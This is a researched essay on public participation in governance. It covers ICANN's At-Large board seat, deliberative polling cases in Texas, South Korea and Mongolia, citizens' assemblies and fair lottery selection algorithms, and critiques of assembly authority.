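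In 2017 León Sánchez, a Mexican lawyer, won the seat by 13 votes to 7 (Murphy, 2017, *Sanchez beats Greenberg to ICANN board seat*). Even Nii Quaynor's 67 votes in 2000 were about five times Sánchez's total. With so few voters, a tie is quite possible, and ICANN's published rules for the 2017 vote allow it to eliminate a candidate at random if voting cannot break a tie.

This system avoids most of the problems of 2000. ICANN knows all twenty voters by name, so nobody can register fake ones. The voters know the subject well, and the vote costs almost nothing. But anyone trying to capture the seat would need to win over only eleven people, and hardly any internet users know that the seat exists. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* makes the fair point that ICANN's directors cannot truthfully call themselves delegates elected by internet users.

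Users gained some further power in October 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining oversight of ICANN. New bylaws gave five groups the right to act together against the board. The At-Large Advisory Committee is one of them, alongside the three Supporting Organizations and the committee that represents governments. They can reject ICANN's budget or changes to its bylaws, and remove directors. Dismissing the whole board requires four of the five to agree and no more than one to object.

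These powers partly address Palfrey's worry that nobody could remove a captured board. But they belong to organisations rather than voters, and users cannot exercise them alone. The advisory committee needs at least two other groups to join it in blocking an ordinary change to the bylaws. Such a rule would probably not have saved the elections in 2002, because the Bildt committee had found little support for an open vote among ICANN's other constituencies.

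## Deliberative polling: how it works and what it has changed

The people who voted in ICANN's election, and those who later posted on its forums, had all selected themselves. A deliberative poll starts from a random sample instead. The organisers survey its members, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the idea in 1988 and owns the trademark. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *What is Deliberative Polling®?* that more than 150 of these polls have been held in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, all with Fishkin as director or academic adviser. Much of the evidence that the method works therefore comes from the people who run it.

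### The method step by step

A full deliberative poll has seven steps, each of which guards against a particular problem.

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and invite its members to an event, usually over a weekend. Nobody can volunteer, so an interest group can't fill the room with its supporters.
2. Members of the sample answer a questionnaire before they see any material. This records their opinions before anyone can influence them, and lets researchers compare those who later attend with those who refuse.
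3. An advisory committee with members from opposing sides checks a booklet of arguments for and against each option. This makes it harder for the organisers to slant the facts.
4. The organisers divide the participants at random into groups of a dozen or so, each with a trained moderator who gives no hint of his or her own views. Random groups keep people from hearing only those who already agree with them, and a good moderator keeps a few confident speakers from taking over.
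5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. The experts have to address what the participants want to know, and a rival can challenge any misleading answer.
6. The participants answer the first questionnaire again, in private. They never vote by a show of hands or draft a joint statement, so there is less pressure to go along with the group.
7. If possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the booklet or attending the event. It shows how far opinion would have moved anyway, for example because of something in the news.

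It would be much cheaper to post everyone the booklet and skip the weekend. But when researchers tested the parts of the method separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, according to Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

### Measuring a change of opinion

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questionnaires at home.

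For one question, people rated how warmly they felt towards each political party from 0 to 100. The table shows the average rating Democrats gave Republicans.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19.49 | 32.56 | +13.07 |
| Control group | 21.75 | 21.06 | −0.69 |

The effect of the weekend is the participants' change minus the control group's change:

13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points

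Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14.89 points on the same measure. The control group's ratings barely changed in either case, so subtracting that change makes little difference. If some national event had raised the control group's ratings by 10 points, only the rest of the increase could have been attributed to the weekend.

This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had gone to Dallas. But the participants may have been more open-minded from the start, because they had agreed to give up a weekend to discuss politics, while the control group had only agreed to fill in forms. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found little sign of this. Before the event, the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were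 thinking clearly.

### Wind power in Texas

In the 1990s, the Texas regulator required electricity companies to consider customers' preferences when planning new supplies. Most customers had never thought about the subject. Companies had tried focus groups, which were small and not very well informed, and public meetings, which mainly attracted people with a lot at stake.

Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls, each with about 175 to 250 customers. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) reported that, across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay extra for purposes such as more wind and solar power rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Many of those willing to pay extra offered only small amounts, and people often pay less than they tell pollsters they will.

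They also became more realistic. Fewer participants wanted renewable energy to be the top priority once they had learned about its cost and reliability at the time, but considerably more wanted it as part of the energy mix.

*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003), a study for the US government's renewable energy laboratory, reports that neither the companies nor the regulator had expected these results. In 1999 the Texas legislature passed a renewable portfolio standard, which requires a certain amount of electricity to come from renewable sources. Between the polls and 2003, Texas added more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity.

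The polls weren't the only cause. National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* points out that the equipment was getting better and cheaper, and that ranchers and oil producers saw money in wind. But the polls seem to have changed the mind of at least one important person, Pat Wood, the regulator's chairman. The Texas Tribune's *Book Excerpt How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) credits them with giving him an "epiphany" about renewable energy.

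None of the eight polls had a control group. Luskin and colleagues argued that this mattered little because electricity was hardly in the news. They worried more that one eloquent expert might have swayed everybody, but 231 experts appeared across the eight polls, 141 of them at only one, and opinion still shifted to a similar extent each time. In each poll, opinion changed by a statistically significant amount on between 32 and 52 per cent of the questions.

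### Two reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 and wanted to phase out nuclear power, but two new reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, were already under construction. His government appointed a committee to find out what an informed public would do with them, and Moon promised to respect its recommendation. The committee surveyed participants individually four times, as in a deliberative poll, and did not ask them for a joint verdict, although many news reports called them a citizens' jury.

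The committee interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and then selected 500 at random, taking account of the country's demographics, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, records that 478 people came to the orientation in September and 471 stayed to the end. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter written by each side, and met for a final three-day session in October.

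The participants supported finishing the reactors by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent. The result went against Moon's own policy, but his spokesman accepted it the same day, as Aju Daily reported, and construction resumed. Of all the cases here, this is the clearest evidence that a deliberative poll can change what a government does, because Moon had said in advance that he would accept the result and then did so.

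The method does not seem to favour one side of the nuclear debate. Matsui (2020) compared the Korean poll with one that the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. In the Japanese poll, support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The comparison is loose, because someone could want to abandon nuclear power eventually and still want to finish two partly built reactors.

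### Mongolia's constitution

Mongolia has gone furthest in writing deliberative polls into law. It started with a local experiment in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, where residents ranked 14 city projects and the mayor ordered the city's borrowing to follow their ranking, according to Stanford News (2017). Gombojav Zandanshatar, a member of parliament, used this success to win over his colleagues. In February 2017 they passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before parliament can amend certain parts of the constitution, including those on the president, the prime minister and parliament.

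The first national poll took place that April, with 669 participants. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, reported these changes in support:

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second chamber to parliament | 61% | 30% |
| Limit presidents to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% |
| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss the cabinet | 57% | 73% |

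The questionnaires also give some idea of why people changed their minds. Initially, 70 per cent of participants thought a second chamber would keep an effective check on the first, but afterwards 38 per cent did. More participants came to believe that the same parties would control both chambers.

The draft amendment that followed left out the second chamber. It also left out a plan to have politicians choose the president, which only a third of participants supported. Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu, a Mongolian law professor, objected that the ruling party had appointed the whole council in charge of the poll and chosen its themes (Odonkhuu (2017), in *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*). The complaint is serious, but the ruling party did not get everything it wanted. Most of the support for having politicians choose the president had come from its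 own members, and most of the support for a second chamber had come from the main opposition party.

The law requires parliament to hold a poll, but parliament does not have to follow the results. When it amended the constitution in 2019, it limited presidents to a single six-year term, even though most participants did not support the idea by the end of the poll.

Mongolia held a second national poll in February 2023, with about 800 participants. By the end, 82 per cent of those with an opinion favoured a larger parliament and 71 per cent favoured electing some members by proportional representation. Parliament then grew from 76 seats to 126, with 48 of them filled proportionally, according to *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. But politicians usually need little persuading to add seats, so this is weaker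 evidence of the poll's influence than the dropping of the proposed second chamber after the 2017 poll.

### Who turns down the invitation

A random sample stays random only if most of the people in it agree to take part. In Texas, between 39 and 48 per cent of those selected answered the first survey, and fewer than a quarter of those who answered came to the weekend. Overall, just under one in ten of the people selected took part. In Fishkin's earlier national polls, the rate was roughly 20 to 35 per cent. It was far higher in Mongolia, where 97 per cent of those selected completed the first interview and 85 per cent of those then invited came, or about 82 per cent overall.

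Refusals can distort a deliberative poll just as self-selection distorts an open vote. If the public is evenly split and supporters of a proposal are 25 per cent more likely than opponents to accept the invitation, about 56 per cent of the participants will be supporters.

Random selection still has two advantages over an open vote. An outside campaign can't easily create such an imbalance, because it doesn't know whom the organisers have invited. The organisers can also check for an imbalance because, unlike ICANN, they have already surveyed many of the people who stayed away.

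Luskin and colleagues made this comparison in Texas. Participants knew more about electricity than those who stayed away, and differed from them on 29 per cent of the factual questions. But they differed on only 6 per cent of the policy questions, which is close to what chance would produce. It is reassuring that those who declined to come had similar views on policy, but the comparison leaves out the more than half of the original sample who never answered the first survey.

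Organisers can also choose participants partly by their opinions. A South Korean poll on electoral reform selected people by region, gender, age and existing views on the issue, according to *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*, from Stanford's CDDRL. This prevents the sample from leaning to one side at the start, provided the survey measuring those views is sound.

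People who turn up for a deliberative poll rarely leave early. All but three of the 526 participants in Dallas finished the weekend, and only seven people dropped out of the poll on the Korean reactors after the orientation.

### Does discussion push people further apart?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme, which he calls the "law of group polarization". If ten people who mildly favour a tax cut discuss it, they will hear mostly arguments for the cut, and each may want to seem at least as keen as the others, so they are likely to end up favouring it more strongly.

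Fishkin and colleagues accept that this happens in ordinary life, where people mostly talk to those who agree with them. They argue that a deliberative poll avoids it by using mixed groups, balanced material and private questionnaires. America in One Room was a good test, because Republicans and Democrats sharply disagreed at the start on 26 of its 47 policy proposals. The table gives average support for five of them, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

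| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
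| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, though not always by moving to the centre. On refugees, Democrats became more firmly opposed to cuts, but Republicans moved further in the same direction. On the minimum wage and the savings bond, Democrats moved more than Republicans. Democratic support for the bond, which a Democratic presidential candidate had made a centrepiece of his campaign, fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

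Some of this convergence might have happened without any discussion. People who answer 0 or 10 on the first questionnaire can only move towards the middle on the second, so random changes of mind will look like moderation. The control group's answers were subject to the same effect, but even after subtracting its changes, the participants who had started at the extremes moved significantly closer together on all 26 proposals.

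The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals, so deliberation seems to narrow wide gaps much more reliably than small ones. There is good evidence that a well-run poll need not polarise people, but slanted material or one-sided groups could still polarise them, as Sunstein fears.

### Do the effects last?

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants again in July 2020, ten months after the event. Their opinions on the 26 divisive proposals had moved much of the way back to where they started, with no clear lasting effect compared with the control group.

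They reply that this hardly matters if the aim is to advise a government. The poll records what people think when the arguments are fresh, and participants naturally forget some of them once they go home. This seems right up to a point, since a jury's verdict stands even if the jurors later forget the evidence. But the forgetting is also a reason for governments to act soon. If a minister cites a poll a year later, many of the participants may no longer agree with its result.

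In the October 2020 survey, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants but by only 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. The researchers found that neither uneven dropout nor different views of the government's response to COVID-19 explained the gap.

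It is still hard to believe that one weekend could shift the vote this much a year later, when its effect on policy opinions had mostly faded. The two groups may have differed in some way that the researchers didn't measure. If the effect is real, Republicans would have some reason to distrust a process that appeared to move so many votes to the Democrats, although Fishkin and colleagues say that a different election could favour the other party.

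### Can 669 people speak for a country?

Support for a second chamber among participants in Mongolia's first poll fell from 61 per cent to 30 per cent after two days of deliberation. Politicians then dropped the idea, but most Mongolians had not deliberated and probably still liked it, so it seems odd to call the decision listening to the public.

Fishkin and Zandanshatar answer that the poll represented "what the entire country would think—if it were thinking in depth". People have little reason to study a question when their own opinion is one among millions, so an ordinary poll often records first impressions. If a patient asks for a drug and then changes her mind after hearing about the side effects, a good doctor goes by her second answer.

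But the patient changed her own mind, whereas in Mongolia 669 people changed theirs on behalf of everyone else. Nobody can fully test a prediction of what the whole country would think if it deliberated too. The eight Texas polls offer some support, since they produced similar results with different samples, experts and moderators, but they can't rule out a bias common to all of them.

A deliberative poll can be a good guide to informed opinion, but unlike ICANN's election, it gives nobody authority over others, even if the prediction is right. A Mongolian who wanted a second chamber had no vote in the poll and didn't choose the people who took part. She can read the arguments that persuaded them, and in 2017 she could watch the experts' answers live on television, but she may still find them unconvincing.

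In South Korea and Mongolia, the polls got their authority from elected politicians, who commissioned them, made the final decisions and had to answer to voters for those decisions. A poll commissioned by a private company could be just as informative, but people who disliked the company's decision could not punish it at an election.

### Time and money

Participants in Texas received $50 for agreeing to come and another $100 to $150 for attending and completing the final questionnaire. For 200 people, that comes to $30,000 to $40,000, not including hotels, meals, moderators or the first round of interviews. A national poll in a large country costs more because most participants have to travel.

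Waiting for the result can cost far more than paying participants. The company building the two Korean reactors stopped work for three months while the public deliberated. It expected to spend about 100 billion won ($88 million) maintaining the site and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

Both national governments moved fairly quickly. The Korean committee finished its work in about three months, including one month of deliberation. Mongolia held its first poll 79 days after passing the law that required it, and the council in charge sent its recommendations to parliament three days after the event. The Mongolian timetable may have been too tight, since Odonkhuu complained that the briefing booklet wasn't available until the event. Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that virtually everyone had received it beforehand or on arrival, but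 anyone who received the 59-page booklet on arrival had little time to read it.

Online polls are cheaper because nobody has to travel or stay in a hotel. Fishkin and colleagues describe software that moderates small groups by video, so organisers don't have to train and pay a moderator for each one. Stanford has used online groups for polls with technology companies, and the same approach could make it affordable to include people from many countries. However, an online sample depends on who has a good internet connection, unless the organisers provide one.

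## Citizens' assemblies: selection by lot, recommendations and follow-through

Members of a citizens' assembly, like participants in a deliberative poll, are chosen by lot and hear from experts. They usually meet over several weekends, and they draft recommendations together and vote on them, whereas a deliberative poll ends with a private questionnaire. The government can then adopt, change or refuse the recommendations. Ireland legalised abortion after an assembly recommended it, while France dropped or weakened much of what its climate assembly proposed.

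### The two-stage lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually hold two draws because, unlike courts selecting jurors, they cannot compel people to serve. They first invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, using quotas for traits such as age, gender and education.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people accept an invitation. At those rates, organisers would have to invite about 35,000 to 86,000 people to fill one of the ten real pools it studied, which had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. The Texas deliberative polls had a higher acceptance rate, just under 10 per cent, but they asked for only one weekend.

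As in deliberative polls, refusals make the assembly partly self-selected, and the effect can be larger because so few people accept. If 4 per cent of a fuel tax's supporters accept but only 2 per cent of its opponents do, an evenly split country will probably get an assembly that is about two-thirds in favour. Quotas for age and gender correct this only to the extent that views on the tax vary with age and gender. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on a blog about government by lottery, gives this reason for doubting that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool.

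Organisers can add a quota for opinion, as South Korea's poll on electoral reform did. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, had a quota for how worried people were about climate change. Such quotas work only for opinions that the organisers think to ask about. Unlike deliberative polls, most assemblies don't survey the people who stay away, which makes it harder to tell how far their members differ from everyone else.

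Low acceptance rates also weaken the protection that random selection gives against capture. If a campaign group makes up 1 per cent of the population, about 100 of every 10,000 invitations will go to its members. If they all accept, and 3 per cent of everyone else does, the group will have about a quarter of the pool.

Ireland tried to prevent this by excluding people who had campaigned on the assembly's topics, though it relied on them to disclose this. Its 2016 assembly also skipped the mass invitation and instead sent interviewers to randomly chosen areas to recruit people until they had met their quotas, which gave the interviewers more discretion than a true lottery would. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records that the organisers replaced 53 members over the assembly's life, 20 of whom had never attended a meeting. In 2018, after the vote on abortion, the assembly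 removed seven new members because their recruitment had broken the rules.

### Drawing fairly from a lopsided pool

Quotas give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others. Suppose ten people volunteer for four seats, and seven of them have degrees. Half of the local population has no degree, so the organisers reserve exactly two seats for people without one. A simple lottery would give everyone a 40 per cent chance. With the quota, the three volunteers without degrees share two seats, so each can have a 67 per cent chance, while the seven graduates share the other two and can each have a 29 per cent chance.

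No method can give the graduate least likely to be chosen more than a two-sevenths chance of a seat (about 29 per cent), because the seven graduates' chances must add up to two. But an organiser who always seated the same two graduates would still meet the quota, and the other five would have no chance.

Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second smallest, and so on. If the organisers in the example would accept either one or two people without degrees, LEXIMIN would seat one 80 per cent of the time and two 20 per cent of the time, giving everyone exactly a 40 per cent chance.

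The example has only 63 possible panels that meet the original quota, so a computer could list them all. Real assemblies have quotas in several categories and far too many possible panels to list. LEXIMIN therefore works in stages:

1. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery among them.
2. It looks for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates the chances.
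3. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel from the finished lottery.

In the pool of 1,727 volunteers, the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. An older, widely used method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 2.6 per cent. The volunteers least likely to be selected under the older method had several traits that were overrepresented in the pool.

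Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers drew up 1,000 numbered panels and picked the winning number with lottery machines. Volunteers could count the panels that included them, so someone on 47 panels knew their chance of selection was 4.7 per cent.

LEXIMIN has a weakness too, because people can raise their chances of selection by lying. In the example, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises their chance from 29 to 50 per cent. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that with more quotas, a well-chosen lie can guarantee a seat, because LEXIMIN raises the smallest chances without limiting the largest. They propose an alternative called Goldilocks that also limits the largest. Organisers could also check people's documents, at least for age and address.

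Another problem is that LEXIMIN draws from a fairly small set of panels, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead make every valid panel equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing names at random and starting again whenever the panel doesn't meet the quotas. The panel is then as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. Their program worked for 78 of 86 real selections.

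All of these methods equalise chances within the pool, so they don't help people who never volunteer. Quotas for single traits can also miss combinations of traits. An assembly of four can meet quotas of two women and two people without degrees even if both people without degrees are men. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports on a research project's call for the European Union to take such combinations into account.

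### Four assemblies and what became of their advice

| Assembly | Members | Duration | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system (2004) | 160 and a chair | 11 months | Adopt the single transferable vote | 57.7% voted for it in 2005, but it needed 60% |
| Ireland, abortion (2016–17) | 99 and a chair | Five weekends in six months | Remove the constitutional ban and let parliament legislate | 66% voted for removal in 2018, and parliament legalised abortion |
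| France, climate (2019–20) | 150 | Seven sessions in nine months | 149 measures | The government adopted some, weakened many and dropped others |
| Ireland, gender equality (2020–21) | 99 and a chair | 15 months, with a break for COVID-19 | 45 recommendations, three on the constitution | The government reworded two of the constitutional changes, and voters rejected both in 2024 |

British Columbia's assembly came closest to deciding something by itself. The provincial government asked it whether to change the voting system and promised to put any new system it proposed to a referendum. The organisers drew by lot a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members. The assembly voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats.

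In May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the change, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. It failed because the government had required 60 per cent. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent. Ontario held a similar assembly in 2006 and 2007 and put its proposal to a referendum, where about 63 per cent of voters rejected it. Both governments held the votes they had promised, but neither province changed its voting system.

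Ireland's constitution had effectively banned abortion since 1983, and only a referendum could remove the ban. Public opinion had shifted by 2016, but even fairly progressive politicians avoided the subject for fear of losing votes, according to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, handed the question to an assembly, whose chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, reported the results to a parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017). Members voted by 87 per cent against keeping the ban in full, and 57 per cent wanted to replace it with a clause leaving the matter to parliament. They then voted on what the law should allow, and 64 per cent favoured abortion without restriction as to reason.

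A committee of parliament broadly endorsed this advice, and the government told voters what law it would introduce if they removed the ban. In May 2018, 66 per cent of them voted to remove it. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between 64 and 66 per cent striking. The match is probably partly luck, because the two votes were on different questions. The members' vote on keeping the ban was closer to the referendum question, and its majority was 87 per cent. Also, even a perfect random sample of 95 people, the number due to attend the final weekend, has a margin of error of about 10 points.

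The French assembly had a much broader task. After the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020, and he immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways.

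The government then weakened many of the others. For example, the assembly wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Macron also promised a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

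### The Irish amendments of 2024

Ireland's constitution refers to a woman's "life within the home" and bases the family on marriage. The Citizens' Assembly (2023) on gender equality recommended protecting families outside marriage too, and replacing the passage on women with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community.

The government proposed a weaker version, in which the state would only "strive" to support care, and only care within families. Its family amendment used the phrase "other durable relationships", which it did not define in law. The American broadcaster VOA reported that Mary Lou McDonald, the leader of the largest opposition party, complained that there was little point in an assembly if the government ignored it. Her party still backed both amendments.

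On 8 March 2024, about 68 per cent of Irish voters rejected the family amendment and 74 per cent rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of about 44 per cent. The care result was the highest No vote in any Irish referendum, according to *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (McMorrow, 2024).

Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, surveyed voters on the day of the referendums. According to its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), 38 per cent of those who voted against the family amendment said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined. On the care amendment, 24 per cent of No voters said the wording was unclear. The campaign was also short, with 44 days between the order setting the date and the vote, and the commission now wants at least 60.

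These figures suggest that the government's drafting greatly reduced support for the amendments, especially the family amendment. The assembly's own wording might still have lost, because some voters may have opposed any change and a stronger duty to pay for care might have put off others.

The result could also be evidence that the assembly was out of touch with the public, but it would be at least as strong evidence that elected politicians were. International IDEA's *Irish voters reject constitutional changes* (2024) notes that every party in parliament except the socially conservative Aontú supported the amendments. Some politicians still support assemblies, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for another, on AI.

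### Why governments followed some advice

Glennon, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, attributes the difference between the two Irish cases mainly to preparation. The abortion assembly had one subject, and voters could see the planned law before the referendum. The gender equality assembly covered topics ranging from childcare to domestic violence, and the government never explained what its amendments would change in practice.

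When a citizens' assembly makes a long list of recommendations, most of the power stays with whoever chooses from it. France's assembly made 149 proposals, so the government could adopt the ones it liked and still claim to have listened. British Columbia's assembly made a single complete proposal, and the government put it to voters.

A promise made beforehand also helps if it names a specific next step. Macron's promise of "without filter" sounded stronger than British Columbia's promise of a referendum, but it let him decide where to send each proposal, and nobody could hold him to it. A government can also keep a precise promise and still make success unlikely, as British Columbia did by setting a 60 per cent threshold for its referendum.

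Politics probably mattered as much as any of this. The Irish public had already moved towards legal abortion, and the assembly gave politicians a safe way to follow. Governments tend to accept advice they already wanted, so a few famous successes can't show how much influence assemblies have. The poll on South Korea's reactors is better evidence, because the president accepted an answer he disliked. Good preparation isn't always enough, since British Columbia and Ontario each had a clear proposal and a promised vote, and both proposals failed.

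### The European Commission's panels

Since 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has regularly held assemblies of about 150 people from all 27 member states, who meet for three weekends before it makes important proposals. The Commission's *People-powered Politics* explains that a third of members must be aged 16 to 25, about three times that group's share of the EU's population. According to *Treating all generations fairly*, recruiters for a 2025 panel on fairness between generations knocked on doors in 150 randomly chosen places, and members were then drawn by lot from those interested.

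The Commission promises only to consider the advice. In spring 2025, a panel made 23 recommendations on the EU's next long-term budget, worth almost €2 trillion. The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens’ Panel recommendations* (2025) reports that the Commission said many had fed into its proposal but gave no examples when a newspaper asked. The recommendation it most clearly adopted called for a strong budget ready for the future, which it was unlikely to refuse. The Commission published the full list but left out the specific actions the panel had suggested under each heading, which would have been the easiest part for outsiders to check.

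The Commission has since begun to report back. In February 2026 it invited the budget panel to hear what had happened to its advice. Members of a 2024 panel on energy efficiency had a similar meeting that month about their 13 recommendations. Missions Publiques' *When Citizens’ Recommendations Influence European Policies* describes "tangible traces" of those recommendations in EU policy and calls such feedback rare. The firm helps run the panels, so it has an interest in their success.

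The most recent panel, on democratic resilience, ended on 22 November 2026. It too produced 23 recommendations, after discussing subjects including political transparency, social media and AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. It is too early to know what will come of the recommendations. The Commission says they will build on its European Democracy Shield, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). But the Commission presented the Shield a year before the panel finished, so the panel could not shape its main outline.

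### Permanent assemblies

Most assemblies disband after they report, so their members can do little if the government ignores them. Several places have tried to solve this by making assemblies permanent. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, with about 80,000 inhabitants, has had a standing citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, who have all served on an assembly before, choose subjects, call new assemblies drawn by lot and follow up on the results. The regional parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

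Paris has a standing assembly of about 100 residents. In 2024 it drafted measures on homelessness, which the city council adopted. The assembly did more than advise, but the elected council still took the final vote.

A government that must give reasons can still reject recommendations, but it is harder for it to claim, as the Commission did, that many of them had some unspecified influence. Catherine Day, who chaired Ireland's gender equality assembly, also asked in her report for a clear explanation whenever the government rejected a recommendation.

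### What an assembly costs

British Columbia's assembly cost about C$5.5 million, or C$34,000 per member. The French one had a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. Climate Assembly UK was much cheaper, at about £520,000 for 108 members, or less than £5,000 each. It met over six weekends, three of them online. Organisers pay for travel, hotels, moderators, experts and usually a daily allowance, so the price depends mostly on how long the members meet and whether they do so in person.

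These assemblies cost hundreds or thousands of times as much per participant as ICANN's election, but an assembly doesn't need many participants. The French assembly cost about eight cents per person affected by the result.

Time is the more serious limit. The Commission's panels take about three months from first session to last, and the French and Canadian assemblies took nine to eleven. Recruitment beforehand and any referendum afterwards add to this. In Ireland, the referendum on abortion came 13 months after the assembly's vote. An assembly is therefore too slow to make urgent decisions itself, though it can set rules for them in advance.

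### Does an assembly ask everyone else for blind deference?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the best-known case against letting assemblies decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she starts from the idea that people in a democracy should be able to see the laws they live under as ones they have reason to accept. Assembly members who hear the evidence may move away from the views of the public they are supposed to resemble, as happened in Mongolia's first national poll.

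Lafont argues that an outsider can't know she would have reached the assembly's conclusion just because its members are people like her. Assemblies are rarely unanimous, so some members who resemble her probably voted each way. In Ireland's assembly, 64 per cent of members favoured unrestricted abortion. An outsider who is asked to obey the majority simply because it deliberated has to defer blindly. She also can't remove the members if she thinks they got it wrong.

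This objection seems right about an assembly whose decisions are final, but it is much weaker against the assemblies described here, because none of them had the final say. Lafont herself supports using assemblies to start a public debate or to challenge a government.

One way to answer her is to follow the assembly with a referendum, as Ireland and British Columbia did. Each voter can then accept or reject the assembly's advice, so nobody has to defer to it. Some voters may still choose to trust the assembly. A survey in British Columbia found that voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they saw its members as ordinary people.

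A referendum also brings back the problems of an open vote, including low turnout and well-funded campaigns. It suits only a few questions, and France could not sensibly have held one on each of the 149 proposals from its climate convention.

Assemblies can also publish their reasons. Ireland's assembly on abortion put all of the roughly 13,000 public submissions online, along with almost 1,000 pages of papers from its speakers. Few people will read all of that, but journalists and opponents can search it for mistakes and report what they find. Outsiders can then judge the arguments without having to trust the people who made them. They may still disagree with the assembly, as they may with a court's judgment, but those who defer to it can do so because of its reasons.

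Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further and defends lotteries as a form of representation in their own right. Her *Open Democracy* (2020) argues that elections are less equal than they look because they favour people who are confident, well connected or rich. A lottery gives everyone the same chance to govern, and frequent turnover keeps members from becoming a ruling class. On this view, people who were not selected accept the result because they had the same chance of being chosen. Voters also defer to elected politicians on most questions, usually without following the arguments.

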